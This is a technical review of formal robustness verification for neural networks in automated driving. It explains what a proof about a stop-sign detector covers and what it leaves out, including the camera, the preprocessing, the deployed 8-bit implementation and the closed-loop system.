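# Verified neural networks in deployed perception and control systems: what a robustness proof covers and what it leaves out

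## What is proved and what is deployed

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained neural network can and cannot do. It is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science that proves such properties of programs. Engineers use neural networks to recognise road signs in camera images and to advise pilots when two aircraft come too close, and a wrong output can hurt people. Testing finds errors only on the inputs someone tries, but a proof can cover a whole set of inputs at once, including ones nobody has recorded.

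Much of the work on image networks concerns robustness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces the interest in it to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can change the class that an accurate network assigns. A robustness proof rules out such changes of class within stated limits. But the proof is usually about a mathematical idealisation of the network, and in a car or an aircraft the network operates alongside much other hardware and software.

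### The standard robustness specification

Most verifiers model a neural network as a function f that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. For a colour image 30 pixels wide and 30 high, n is 2,700, because each of the 900 pixels has three colour values. The m outputs are scores, one per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The arithmetic inside f is exact, on real numbers with unlimited digits, and this idealised f is called the theoretical network.

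The standard robustness specification takes one reference input x and a small number ε, and requires that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the class of f(x′) is the class of f(x).

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring distance between two inputs. A common choice is the largest change to any single pixel value, which lets every pixel change by up to ε at once and in any combination. The inputs within ε of x form the norm ball around x. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use an equivalent form that is easier to compute with. They subtract each rival class's score from the original class's score and require every difference to be at least zero throughout the ball. The smallest difference at a given input is the margin.

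Even a ball so small that all its images would look the same to a driver contains far too many images to test one by one. If each of the 2,700 values can stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are 3 to the power 2,700 different images, a number with about 1,290 digits.

The formula does not require the class to be correct, so a network that answers "stop sign" to every input is perfectly robust. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) explain in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the ideal is to match what a human would see, and nobody can write that down as a formula. They therefore consider one decision at a time. The user picks an image and a region around it in which a human is assumed to give every image the same label, then tries to prove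 that the network's label stays constant there. Human judgement therefore enters through the choice of x and ε, before any proof starts.

A proof about one image therefore carries no information about the next one. Engineers would like a statement about every input the network will receive in use, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, that set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a collection of small balls around the training images.

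### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that receives a network and a specification and returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if every specification for which it returns true is true, and complete if it returns true for every true specification. Soundness is the property that matters for safety. Neither property implies the other. A program that always returns unknown is sound but useless. A program that searches for a counterexample and returns true whenever it fails to find one is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, but a result of true from it does not prove the specification.

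A toy network with two input pixels, a and b, shows how the proofs work. Both pixels are 0.5 in the reference image and ε is 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes h = 2a − b, which must then lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and the margin is h − a + 0.3. A simple verifier takes the worst value of each term separately, gets 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.1, and returns "unknown" because this bound is negative. But the specification is true, since substituting for h turns the margin into a − b + 0.3, which never drops below 0.1. The simple verifier fails to prove it because it treats h and a as independent, although h increases with a.

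The two standard remedies are to carry the formula for h through the calculation instead of its range, or to split the problem into cases. When a is between 0.4 and 0.5, the simple bound becomes 0, and when a is between 0.5 and 0.6, it becomes 0.1. Neither is negative, so the proof is done. The best current tools rely on this kind of splitting, called branch and bound. It gets slow because each neuron in a real network may bend its output at some threshold, which multiplies the number of cases to check. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case.

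*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition that shows how far the tools reach. Each instance consists of one network, one specification and one time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the main track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. The second track included a road-sign benchmark of 45 instances, built from three small networks with weights restricted to plus or minus one, three images for each network, and five values of ε. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of them and proved none. Nine images and three unusual networks are weak evidence about sign recognition in general, but the results show that a specification which is easy to state may be false.

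A verification method can also be sound while the program that implements it has bugs. In one benchmark from the same competition, all 50 instances contain a hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, wrongly reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA, which finished fourth, for 18. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of the international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, gives engineers a methodology for using formal methods to assess robustness. Its first edition is still current.

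### From the scene to the brakes

A car approaches a stop sign. Its camera photographs the road, software shrinks the photograph, and a detector (a network that locates and labels objects) searches it for signs. Several more programs run between the detector's output and the brakes. The figures in this example are invented but typical.

| Stage | What happens | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A stop sign stands at the roadside, at dusk, in light rain | Light |
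| Sensor | A camera takes 30 frames a second | A full-size colour image |
| Preprocessing | Software decodes the image, converts its colours and resizes it | An array of numbers, x |
| Network | A detector with 8-bit weights processes the array | Thousands of raw boxes with scores |
| Post-processing | A score threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS), which deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, thin out the boxes | One box with the label "stop sign" |
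| Tracker | Software links boxes across frames and accepts the sign after several sightings | A sign at an estimated distance |
| Planner | Software matches the sign to the car's lane | A point at which to stop |
| Controller | Software compares speed with remaining distance | A brake command |
| Vehicle | The car slows | A new position, and so a new scene |

In symbols, let s be the state of the world at one moment, including the car. Write C for the camera, P for preprocessing, r for the network as it runs on the car's computer, N for post-processing, T for the tracker, L for the planner and K for the controller. The brake command is then

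command = K(L(T(N(r(P(C(s)))))))

and the vehicle's physics turns s and the command into the next s, from which the camera takes its next picture. (The tracker also has a memory of earlier frames, which the formula leaves out.) This is a closed loop: an error in one frame alters what the camera sees in later ones.

The usual robustness specification covers only the step from the array that P outputs to the network's raw scores, for one frame, and it uses f in place of r. For example, an object-detection benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Kaulen and colleagues define the property on the raw output. Under any allowed change to the pixels, at least one box must still predict the same object with a confidence above a threshold. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 instances. The property does not cover whether NMS would keep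 that box.

### From the proved property to the stop line

Suppose that an engineer has used a sound verifier on the car's detector and obtained the same kind of result. The proved property is:

*For every array whose values all lie within 2/255 of those in one particular resized photograph, at least one raw box computed by f has the label "stop sign" with a confidence above 0.5.*

What the public wants from the car is:

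*Whenever the car approaches a stop sign in the conditions for which it is approved, it comes to rest before the line.*

The proof covers the neighbourhood of one photograph, while the deployed tracker receives many different images of the sign as the car approaches. At 50 km/h, braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 32 metres to stop, plus about 7 metres for half a second of delay in the software and the brakes. The tracker therefore has to accept the sign at least 39 metres before the line. If the sign first becomes legible at 80 metres, the camera takes nearly ninety frames between those two distances, and in each frame the sign is a little larger and in a slightly different place.

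To get from the first statement to the second, somebody has to establish all of the following, or something that does the same work:

1. On any approach, in any permitted light and weather, enough of the arrays that reach the network lie within 2/255 of some photograph that has its own proof.
2. The car's preprocessing produces the same arrays as the software that prepared those photographs.
3. The compiled 8-bit detector r agrees with f, or at least stays close enough to keep the confidence above 0.5.
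4. The box with the right label is in the right place, and NMS does not delete it in favour of a wrong one.
5. The tracker accepts the sign by the 39-metre mark, even if the detector misses a few frames, and does not drop it afterwards.
6. The planner assigns the sign to the correct lane and puts the stopping point before the line.
7. The brakes deliver the planned deceleration on a wet road.
8. Braking does not itself produce views that the proofs leave out. It tips the nose of the car down, for instance, and the camera with it.

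None of these eight is unusual, and engineers already have tests or calculations for several. The robustness proof supplies none of them, but they are needed to connect what it proves to how the system behaves on the road. The manufacturer has to bring them together in a safety case, its structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

### Two gaps

The assumption that r agrees with f differs from the others because it concerns whether the proof is about the right object at all. Szász and colleagues define the deployed network r as f run in a particular environment, including the number format, the hardware, the software's optimisations and the order of additions. Because computers round their results and the order of operations varies from run to run on many systems, r may have several possible outputs for a single input where f has exactly one. A verifier can therefore be sound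 for f and still return true for a specification that r violates. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested target f.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this the implementation gap and add a further step to it. The verifier normally reads a copy of the network converted to an exchange format called ONNX. No reverse translation exists to carry the guarantee back to the original, yet most publications assume that the guarantee still holds there. The stop-sign example therefore involves at least three versions of the detector: the one the engineers trained, the copy the verifier read, and the 8-bit program in the car.

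The other gap is coverage. Even a flawless proof about r would cover only the steps from the input array to the raw scores, leaving out the camera, NMS, the tracker and the brakes. Conversely, a proof about an idealised model of the whole car, in exact arithmetic, would cover the full chain but apply to a different network from the one deployed.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe what it would take to close the coverage gap, at least for the software. Their scheme has three lemmas. The first, which verifiers deal with, is that the network has some property, such as robustness. The second is that *any* network with this property, combined with its preprocessing and output conversion, solves the real task, which here is finding stop signs in camera images. The third is that any component that solves this task makes the complete program meet its requirement.

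The word "any" makes the second lemma hard, because the proved property must include everything about the network that the rest of the argument relies on. Robustness in a ball around one photograph falls far short of this, since a network could satisfy it while recognising the stop sign nowhere else, and a car using that network would drive through the next junction. More photographs and larger balls help, but the lemma remains false as long as the car can encounter a stop sign whose image lies outside all of them. Merely counting proved instances does not seem to reveal this problem.

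Another research community verifies the controller and vehicle together as a closed loop. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 12 such benchmarks and observed that most verification work still treats networks in isolation. In one benchmark, similar to the braking example, a car follows another that slows suddenly, and the tool must prove that the gap stays safe for the next five seconds. The network receives five numbers as inputs, including the distance to the leading car and the relative speed, and the model has no camera. A camera could in principle be added by using a second, learned model to generate the images, but *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that such *pixel-level* models remain difficult to scale in a closed loop.

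## From the physical scene to the sensor: real-world changes and pixel norm balls

The usual robustness proof covers a norm ball, the set of all pixel arrays within ε of one photograph. On the road, the image changes when the sun goes behind a cloud, the car moves, or rain falls on the windscreen, and the pattern of each change depends on the scene and the optics. These patterns overlap little with the norm ball, so the proof has limited value on the road.

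### Two different sets of images

Suppose the ball lets each pixel value change by 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, four times as much as in the stop-sign example. If the scene gets 10% brighter, a pixel with the value 200 rises by 20 levels to 220, so the brighter photograph lies outside the ball. At this pixel, the ball allows a brightness change of only 4%. Movement can change pixel values even more. When the image shifts sideways by one pixel, a value next to a sharp black-white edge changes by 255 levels. A ball wide enough to include that shift contains every possible image, including photographs of other signs, so the specification would be false for any network that can tell two signs apart.

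The mismatch also runs the other way. The photographs that a camera can take of a fixed scene in fixed light depend on six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. Light and weather add a few more, perhaps a dozen in all. But the ball lets all 2,700 values of a 30-by-30 colour image vary independently. Physical images form a thin sheet inside it, and nearly everything else in the ball is faint noise that no scene produces. (A real sensor does add noise of its own, but it is extremely unlikely to hit on one particular pattern that changes the network's answer.)

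The two-pixel network from the previous section has margin a − b + 0.3, and both pixels start at 0.5. A 32% rise in brightness raises both pixels by 0.16, so the margin stays at 0.3. But the ball with ε = 0.16 also contains the input a = 0.34, b = 0.66, where the margin is −0.02 and the class changes. A sound verifier therefore cannot prove robustness at this ε, even though no change in brightness could cause the error. The counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for the road-sign networks may be of this kind. They refute the specification, but a camera might never produce such images.

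### From daylight to sensor noise

A change in lighting multiplies pixel values by a common factor if the whole scene brightens evenly and the exposure stays fixed. A shadow or a low sun changes only part of the image.

**Pose** is the position and orientation of the camera relative to the scene. Suppose the camera in the stop-sign example has 32 pixels per degree and the sign stands 4 metres to the side of its path. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car covers 46 centimetres between frames. When the sign is 80 metres away, this moves its image by about half a pixel. That is enough to change a pixel value on a sharp black-white edge by about 135 levels, so a ball around one frame does not contain the next one. By the time the sign is 39 metres away, the image of a sign 75 centimetres wide has grown from 17 pixels across to 35.

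**Weather** affects both the image and the distance a car needs to stop. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on stop signs, mostly in the driving simulator CARLA, to see whether the detectors' average confidence was above a threshold while the car could still stop. At 30 miles per hour and with a reaction time of one second, their formula gives a stopping distance of 25.8 metres on dry asphalt and 50.7 on wet. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, reduced performance most, and the effect grew with distance. Bad weather can therefore nearly double the distance at which a detector has to recognise the sign, while also making recognition at that distance less likely. These effects may differ in size on a production car, because all five detectors had general-purpose training on everyday photographs and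 real footage served only as a qualitative check.

**Localized patches**, such as stickers, dirt or graffiti, change a few pixels by any amount. They are among the easiest changes in this list to specify. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, the set of patched images has a simple formula that a verifier can use directly. In a 30-by-30 color image, a 5-by-5 patch lets 75 values vary and fixes the other 2,625. There are 676 possible positions for the patch, so a full proof takes 676 queries.

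**The lens** is the first part of the camera that light reaches. Scratches and dirt change pixel intensities, while a misaligned lens or a curved windscreen moves pixels to the wrong position.

A camera's exposure depends on earlier images. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad et al., 2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, describes a feedback loop in which software uses each image to adjust the sensor's settings. When a car leaves a tunnel, for example, the first bright frames may be taken with settings chosen for the dark. Many automotive sensors also merge several images taken with different settings to capture a wider range of brightness.

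**Motion blur** builds up while the sensor collects light. If the car turns at 10 degrees a second and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, every edge smears over about 3 pixels.

A camera with a **rolling shutter** reads its sensor line by line, which Kühr and colleagues describe as common in the CMOS sensors that most cameras use. If reading all 1,080 lines takes 20 milliseconds, the same turn shifts the bottom line about 6 pixels relative to the top one, and vertical posts lean. Across a sign 35 lines high, the shift is only 0.2 pixels, but it still changes pixel values on a sharp edge by about 50 levels.

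**Sensor noise** is the closest match to a norm ball among the changes discussed here, because it changes each value a little and more or less independently. But the size of those changes has no hard limit. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 levels, a value changes by more than 8 levels about six times in 100,000. Roughly one in six images with 2,700 values therefore has at least one value outside the ball.

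These causes also combine. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) list 22 factors that degrade automotive cameras, in five groups: differences between individual units, ageing, usage, environment and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. They classify each factor by whether it alters pixel intensity, pixel position or both, and give it two or three states, such as normal, low and high. After removing impossible combinations, they count 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in the five groups. Each situation is meant to yield a requirement of the form "at 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians under these conditions". If situations from different groups can coincide, as an old lens and a dark night can, there are about 80 million combinations. This is a position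 paper and reports no measurements. A verifier could not yet use its states, because a state such as "low" for lens scratches must first be defined numerically.

### Specifications over physical parameters

The remedy is to put the cause of the change into the specification instead of its size in pixels. Let θ be a list of physical quantities, such as an angle, a distance or a brightness factor, and let g be a function that computes the image from them. The user chooses a box Θ of permitted values, and the specification becomes

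for every θ in Θ, the class of f(g(θ)) is the class of f(x).

For brightness, g(θ) = (1 + θ)x, with θ between −0.1 and 0.1. This function acts as an extra layer in front of the network, so the verifier has one uncertain input, θ, instead of 2,700, and the pixel values change together as they do in reality.

Rotation takes more work. For each pixel of the rotated image, g calculates where that point lay in the original. The answer usually falls between four pixels, so g takes an average of them, weighted by closeness. This is bilinear interpolation. The exact set of rotated images has a shape that verifiers cannot handle, so they need a simpler set that contains it. The crudest choice is an interval for each pixel, running from the lowest to the highest value it takes at any angle in the range. Linear bounds are tighter. They enclose each pixel between two straight lines,

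Aθ + B ≤ g(θ) ≤ A′θ + B′,

and because θ is the same for all pixels, they preserve part of the link between them.

A white line one pixel wide on a black background shows why interpolation makes such bounds loose. If the line shifts by t pixels, with t between −1 and 1, the middle pixel has the value 255 × (1 − |t|) and its left or right neighbour gains the brightness it loses, so the three values always add up to 255. Intervals allow each of the three to be anything from 0 to 255, and the sum anything from 0 to 765. Linear bounds narrow the sum to between 0 and 510. They cannot be tighter because each pixel's value has a kink at t = 0, which a straight line cannot follow. If the verifier splits the range there, the linear bounds become exact and give a sum of 255, while the intervals still allow anything from 0 to 510. In a real rotation, one split does not remove every kink, because a pixel's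 value has a kink wherever the point it is sampled from crosses a grid line, and this happens at different angles for different pixels.

Two early tools compute these bounds differently. Semantify-NN (2020) bounds each operation inside g separately, including sines, cosines and absolute values, so the errors in the bounds accumulate. DeepG (2019) treats g as a single function. It samples some angles and fits a line under the sampled pixel values. Then it computes how fast the gap between pixel and line can change with the angle, and lowers the line just enough to rule out a crossing between samples. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaces DeepG's slow optimisation steps with formulas that run in parallel on a graphics processor. For rotations of up to 10 degrees either way on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, DeepG and the newer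 method both certify 65 of 100 test images, 74 of which the network classifies correctly without rotation. The newer method takes under 8 seconds per image, compared with about 40 minutes for DeepG.

Splitting the range into smaller steps allows more images to be certified. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of images with 6-degree steps and 98% with 1-degree steps. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) handles the kinks more directly, using bounds made of several straight pieces. It certifies 91% with 6-degree steps, but takes 28 seconds per image, compared with about one second for Cohen and colleagues. Cohen's team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify runway detection during landing. So far its method covers only classification, and on TinyImageNet,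 a harder set of small photographs, it certifies 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

Randomized smoothing avoids bounds on the network's inner workings altogether. It replaces the network with a vote: the smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer. The survey by Yan and Yin (2025), *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, gives the resulting guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class wins with probability p₁ and the runner-up with p₂, then the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

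R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is its Euclidean length. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 99% and 1%, R is 0.58. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a single value that flips from black to white already amounts to a change of 1. Noise on the pixels therefore runs into the same trouble as the norm ball.

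*TSS* (2020) adds the noise to θ instead, so that the vote is taken over randomly brightened copies, for instance. The simplest version of the proof requires a "resolvable" transformation, which roughly means that two changes in a row must equal one change with a parameter that can be calculated. Brightness qualifies, since two increases of 10% equal one of 21%, but rotation does not, because each rotation interpolates the image again and blurs it further. *GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to more transformations that are not resolvable, and certified 39.7% of CIFAR-10 images against rotational blur and 25.0% against defocus blur. All these guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, so they are useful only if the car also runs the vote. They are also statistical, because the winning probabilities have to be estimated from samples.

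### Moving the camera in three dimensions

Rotating a flat photograph poorly approximates moving a camera. When a real camera moves, near objects shift more than far ones and uncover what was behind them. Flat surfaces such as runways and road signs are easier to handle because a formula called a homography maps any view of a plane to any other. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses this formula to derive linear pixel bounds directly from the camera's pose, and its experiments exposed weaknesses to camera motion in competition benchmarks and in a runway classifier.

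*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) handles scenes with depth. It starts from a realistic 3D reconstruction, either a network that gives the colour and density at each point in space or a cloud of up to a million coloured, translucent blobs called Gaussian splats. To render splats from one viewpoint, a program projects each blob onto the image, works out its opacity at every pixel, sorts the blobs by distance and blends their colours from front to back. Abstract rendering carries linear bounds through these steps for a whole range of viewpoints at once. Sorting is the hardest step because an uncertain viewpoint may make the order uncertain too, and bounds on each blob's position in the order can then count the same blob several times. To avoid this, the method compares blobs in pairs, checking only which one is in front. This gives the same colour for a fixed viewpoint and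 tighter bounds for a range.

They then passed the bounds to an existing verifier. In one test, a camera circles an airplane at a distance of 40 metres, along a path divided into 62,832 steps. The network classified every sampled image correctly in 96.0% of the steps, and the verifier certified 74.5% of the steps. For a truck, 71.8% of the steps passed sampling and 31.9% were certified. A detector based on YOLOv2 detected a second truck in all sampled steps of a short straight movement, and the verifier certified 71.0% of them. Nobody has found an error, or ruled one out, in the steps that passed sampling but were not certified.

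Part of that gap comes from treating each pixel's colour separately, which Ji and colleagues list as a limitation. Doing so loses the links between neighbouring pixels, as the intervals did for the white line. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Abstract Rendering*, measured how loose the bounds are. In a scene with a tree-lined road, they let the camera move by up to 10 metres either way. With 100 steps, the average distance between a pixel's upper and lower bounds was 0.47, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. The same distance calculated from sampled images was 0.18. Doubling the number of steps reduced the average distance from 0.47 to 0.41 but raised the running time from 48 minutes to 82.

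Each step around the airplane corresponds to 4 millimetres of camera travel and took about a second. At the same step size and speed, covering the 41 metres between the point where the stop sign becomes legible and the last point for accepting it would take about 10,000 steps, or three hours. If the car could also be anywhere within a metre-wide strip, the computation would take about a month for one sign under one lighting condition. This is still an improvement on the earlier certificates for camera motion by Hu and colleagues in 2022, which relied on smoothing over the pose. According to Ji and colleagues, those certificates needed a dense 3D point cloud and held only for narrow ranges.

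### Camera and lidar together

Many automated cars combine the camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a cloud of points. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) gives the first certificates for detectors that fuse the two. In its scenarios, a car ahead rotates by up to 30 degrees either way, or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. Throughout the range, the detector's confidence that there is a car must stay at 0.8 or more, and its 3D box must have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the true box, meaning that they share at least half of the volume they cover together.

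The method is a form of smoothing. It adds noise to the image and, at a separately chosen strength, to the point cloud, and takes the median of the detector's outputs. To cover a continuous range of angles, it places a grid over the range and measures how far any input in between can lie from the nearest grid input. Call these distances Mx for the image and Mp for the point cloud, and the noise levels σx and σp. The median confidence at any angle is then at least as high as the lowest value, over all grid angles, of the q-th percentile, where

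q = Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)).

If Mx equals σx and Mp is zero, q is 0.16, so the certificate uses the 16th percentile instead of the median. A finer grid brings q closer to one half and tightens the bound. For rotation, the team drew 1,000 noise samples at each of 600 steps of 0.1 degrees and set the certificate's overall confidence at 95%.

They tested 62 simulated scenarios for each kind of movement. The table gives the share that they could certify for four of the detectors.

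| Detector | Sensors | Rotation to 30°: confidence | Rotation to 30°: IoU | 10 to 15 m: confidence | 10 to 15 m: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's introduction highlights certified detection in all scenarios and a certified IoU in 53.23%, both for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but these figures belong to different detectors. FocalsConv always detects the car but has no certificate for its location. CLOCs meets the confidence criterion in 31 of the 62 scenarios and the IoU criterion in 33, so it meets both in at least 2 and at most 31. A planner that has to keep its distance from the car needs both. Fusion is also not always better than lidar alone. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, the lidar-only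 SECOND has a certified IoU in every scenario and CLOCs in 69%, although the smoothed SECOND does not keep its confidence at 0.8 throughout the range in any scenario.

The guarantee assumes that, within a small enough grid step, no two inputs lie further apart than the inputs at the ends of the step. This can fail for a picket fence, because a shift of exactly one picket produces identical images at both ends of the step and different images in between. Very small steps should avoid the problem, but in the appendix to its 2024 preprint, *COMMIT* describes the assumption as hard to prove and supports it with random samples. For rotation, those samples come from 0.06-degree intervals, which are narrower than the 0.1-degree steps used in the certification. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed detector and to images of 64 by 87 pixels from one simulated town.

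### Who verifies the camera model?

With these methods, the proof's relevance depends on the accuracy of g rather than the choice of ε. If the formula, reconstruction or simulator that produces the images is wrong, the proof covers images that the car will never receive, which was also the objection to norm balls. Ji and colleagues say that their analysis is correct only if the reconstructed scene matches reality. The *COMMIT* experiments give reason for concern, because MonoCon has an average precision of 100% on the simulated data and 19.03% on the moderate level of KITTI, a standard set of real driving recordings. The simulated test frames also come from the same town as the training frames, which probably makes them easier, so the difference does not measure the simulator's errors alone.

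The best reply is that engineers can measure the parameters of g. They can survey the camera's height and angle, calibrate its lens, log how far the car's nose dips under braking, and record the range of light in which the car drives. They have no comparable way to measure whether ε should be 2 levels or 8 on a wet evening. The reply is strongest when g comes from known geometry. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses such a model for a camera that looks at a known flat target, with parameters derived from coordinate transformations rather than learned from data. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also models the camera's geometry and certifies estimates of all six pose numbers. The reply is weaker for learned camera models, whose inputs may not correspond to anything measurable, and for fog, dirt or graffiti, whose possible effects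 can hardly be described by a few numbers.

Measurement can also bound the error that remains in g. An engineer takes photographs from surveyed positions, compares each with its predicted image g(θ) and records the largest difference, e. The specification then requires the right class for every θ in Θ and every image within e of g(θ). This is a more suitable use of the norm ball, as an allowance for sensor noise and modelling error around each predicted image. However, the largest error in a sample is not a proven maximum, and a misalignment of just a tenth of a pixel produces differences of 25 levels at sharp edges. Engineers can keep e small by adding the misalignment to θ as a horizontal and a vertical shift, but then the verifier has two more ranges to split.

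## Image preprocessing: decoding, resizing and colour conversion

A camera model g predicts the picture that a camera takes, but the network does not receive that picture directly. Software in the camera and the car first converts the sensor's readings into the input tensor, the array that the robustness proof covers. If the verifier's array was prepared with different software, the car's array may lie outside the norm ball, even when the scene and the lens match the model exactly.

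### From raw sensor values to the input tensor

Each point on an image sensor converts light into electrons. The sensor clips this charge at a fixed maximum, amplifies it and converts it to a whole number (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021, *All You Need is RAW*). The sensing points cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters. The common Bayer pattern has one red, one blue and two green filters in every two-by-two square. Kühr and colleagues note that car makers also use patterns with clear filters in place of some of the coloured ones.

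The image signal processor (ISP) turns this mosaic into a picture. One step, demosaicing, estimates the missing colours from neighbouring points. With a Bayer pattern, two thirds of the colour values in the finished image are estimates. The ISP also reduces the number of brightness levels, corrects colours and tones, and removes noise. It often scales and compresses the image.

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. A decoder then adds the patterns up. The JPEG standard does not require every decoder to return exactly the same pixels (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, 2019). JPEG also stores brightness separately from colour, so the decoder has to calculate red, green and blue. To calculate red, the image library Pillow multiplies a stored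 colour value between −128 and 127 by 1.402, while OpenCV multiplies it by 1.403. The two results therefore differ by at most 0.13 levels before rounding and one level after.

OpenCV orders colour channels blue, green, red by default, while many networks expect red, green, blue. If the software confuses the two orders, a red stop-sign pixel with the values 200, 30 and 30 becomes blue, and two of its three values change by 170.

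Next, the software resizes the image, usually by computing each new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby original pixels. Finally, normalization subtracts an average from every value and divides the result by a standard deviation.

### How resizing changes ε

Write the full-size image as a list of numbers x and the resize as a matrix R, so that the small image is Rx. If every value in x changes by at most ε, the i-th value of the small image changes by at most

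ε × (|Rᵢ₁| + |Rᵢ₂| + … ),

where Rᵢ₁, Rᵢ₂ and so on are the weights in row i. The change reaches this limit when every pixel with a positive weight rises by ε and every pixel with a negative weight falls by ε. The new radius is therefore ε times the largest row sum of |R|.

Bilinear interpolation uses positive weights that add up to 1, so if each input pixel changes by at most ε, each resized pixel also changes by at most ε. Bicubic interpolation uses four pixels in each direction and gives the outer ones negative weights, which keeps edges sharp but can enlarge the change. At the midpoint between two pixels, the weights are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. They add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.25, so the new pixel can change by up to 1.25ε. For example, four grey pixels with the value 100 produce a new pixel of 100, but with ε = 8 they can change to 92, 108, 108 and 92, which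 produces 110. In two dimensions the factor is 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.5625, so a change of 8 levels can become 12.5, or 13 after rounding to whole levels.

This case is common, because halving an image places every new pixel at a midpoint. But software libraries use the name "bicubic" for several sets of weights. Some libraries use larger negative weights, and others apply anti-aliasing, which spreads the weights over more pixels to suppress false patterns in the smaller image.

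| Method for halving an image | Factor in one dimension | Factor in two dimensions | 8 levels become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Bicubic with anti-aliasing | 1.19 | 1.41 | 11.3 |
| Bicubic, outer weights −1/16 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 12.5 |
| Bicubic, outer weights −3/32 | 1.38 | 1.89 | 15.1 |

An engineer with a finished proof needs to reverse the calculation to find how large a change in the full-size image the proof covers. With outer weights of −1/16, a proof for changes of up to 8 levels at the network's input covers changes of up to 5 levels in the full-size image. The stop-sign proof, which holds for up to 2 levels at the input, covers changes of up to 1 level in the full-size image.

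Colour conversion is also linear until the software rounds the result. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between training and deployment software, gives the formulas for a common video format. Apart from a constant, blue is 1.164 times the brightness value plus 2.017 times one of the colour values, so an error of one level in every value of a video frame can change blue by up to 3.18 levels. If the software then halves the image with bicubic resizing, the error can grow to 5 levels at the network's input, which is outside the 2-level ball.

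Normalization changes the unit in which ε is measured. On a scale from 0 to 1, typical standard deviations for red, green and blue are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Dividing by 0.225 multiplies every difference by about 4.4, so a change of 2 levels, or 0.0078, becomes 0.035 in the normalized tensor. If an engineer overlooks this and enters 0.0078 as the radius for normalized values, the ball allows a change of only 0.45 levels. If the software also rounds images to whole levels before normalizing them, any two different images differ by at least one level somewhere, so the ball contains no other image the network could receive and the proof covers no more than a single test run. The opposite mistake makes the ball 4.4 times too large, but a proof for that ball still covers the intended changes.

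### Measured effects of a mismatch

*SysNoise*, a study from SenseTime, Yale and Beihang University, trained each network with one fixed set of software and then changed individual steps at test time. For preprocessing, it compared four decoders (Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg and Nvidia's DALI) and 11 resizing methods: the Pillow and OpenCV versions of bilinear, nearest-neighbour, bicubic and Lanczos interpolation, Pillow's box and Hamming filters, and OpenCV's area averaging. It also tested the effect of converting images from RGB to the video format YUV and back. Other tests changed steps inside and after the network, including 8-bit inference and a detail of box decoding. The study covered 26 image classifiers, five detectors and three networks that label every pixel.

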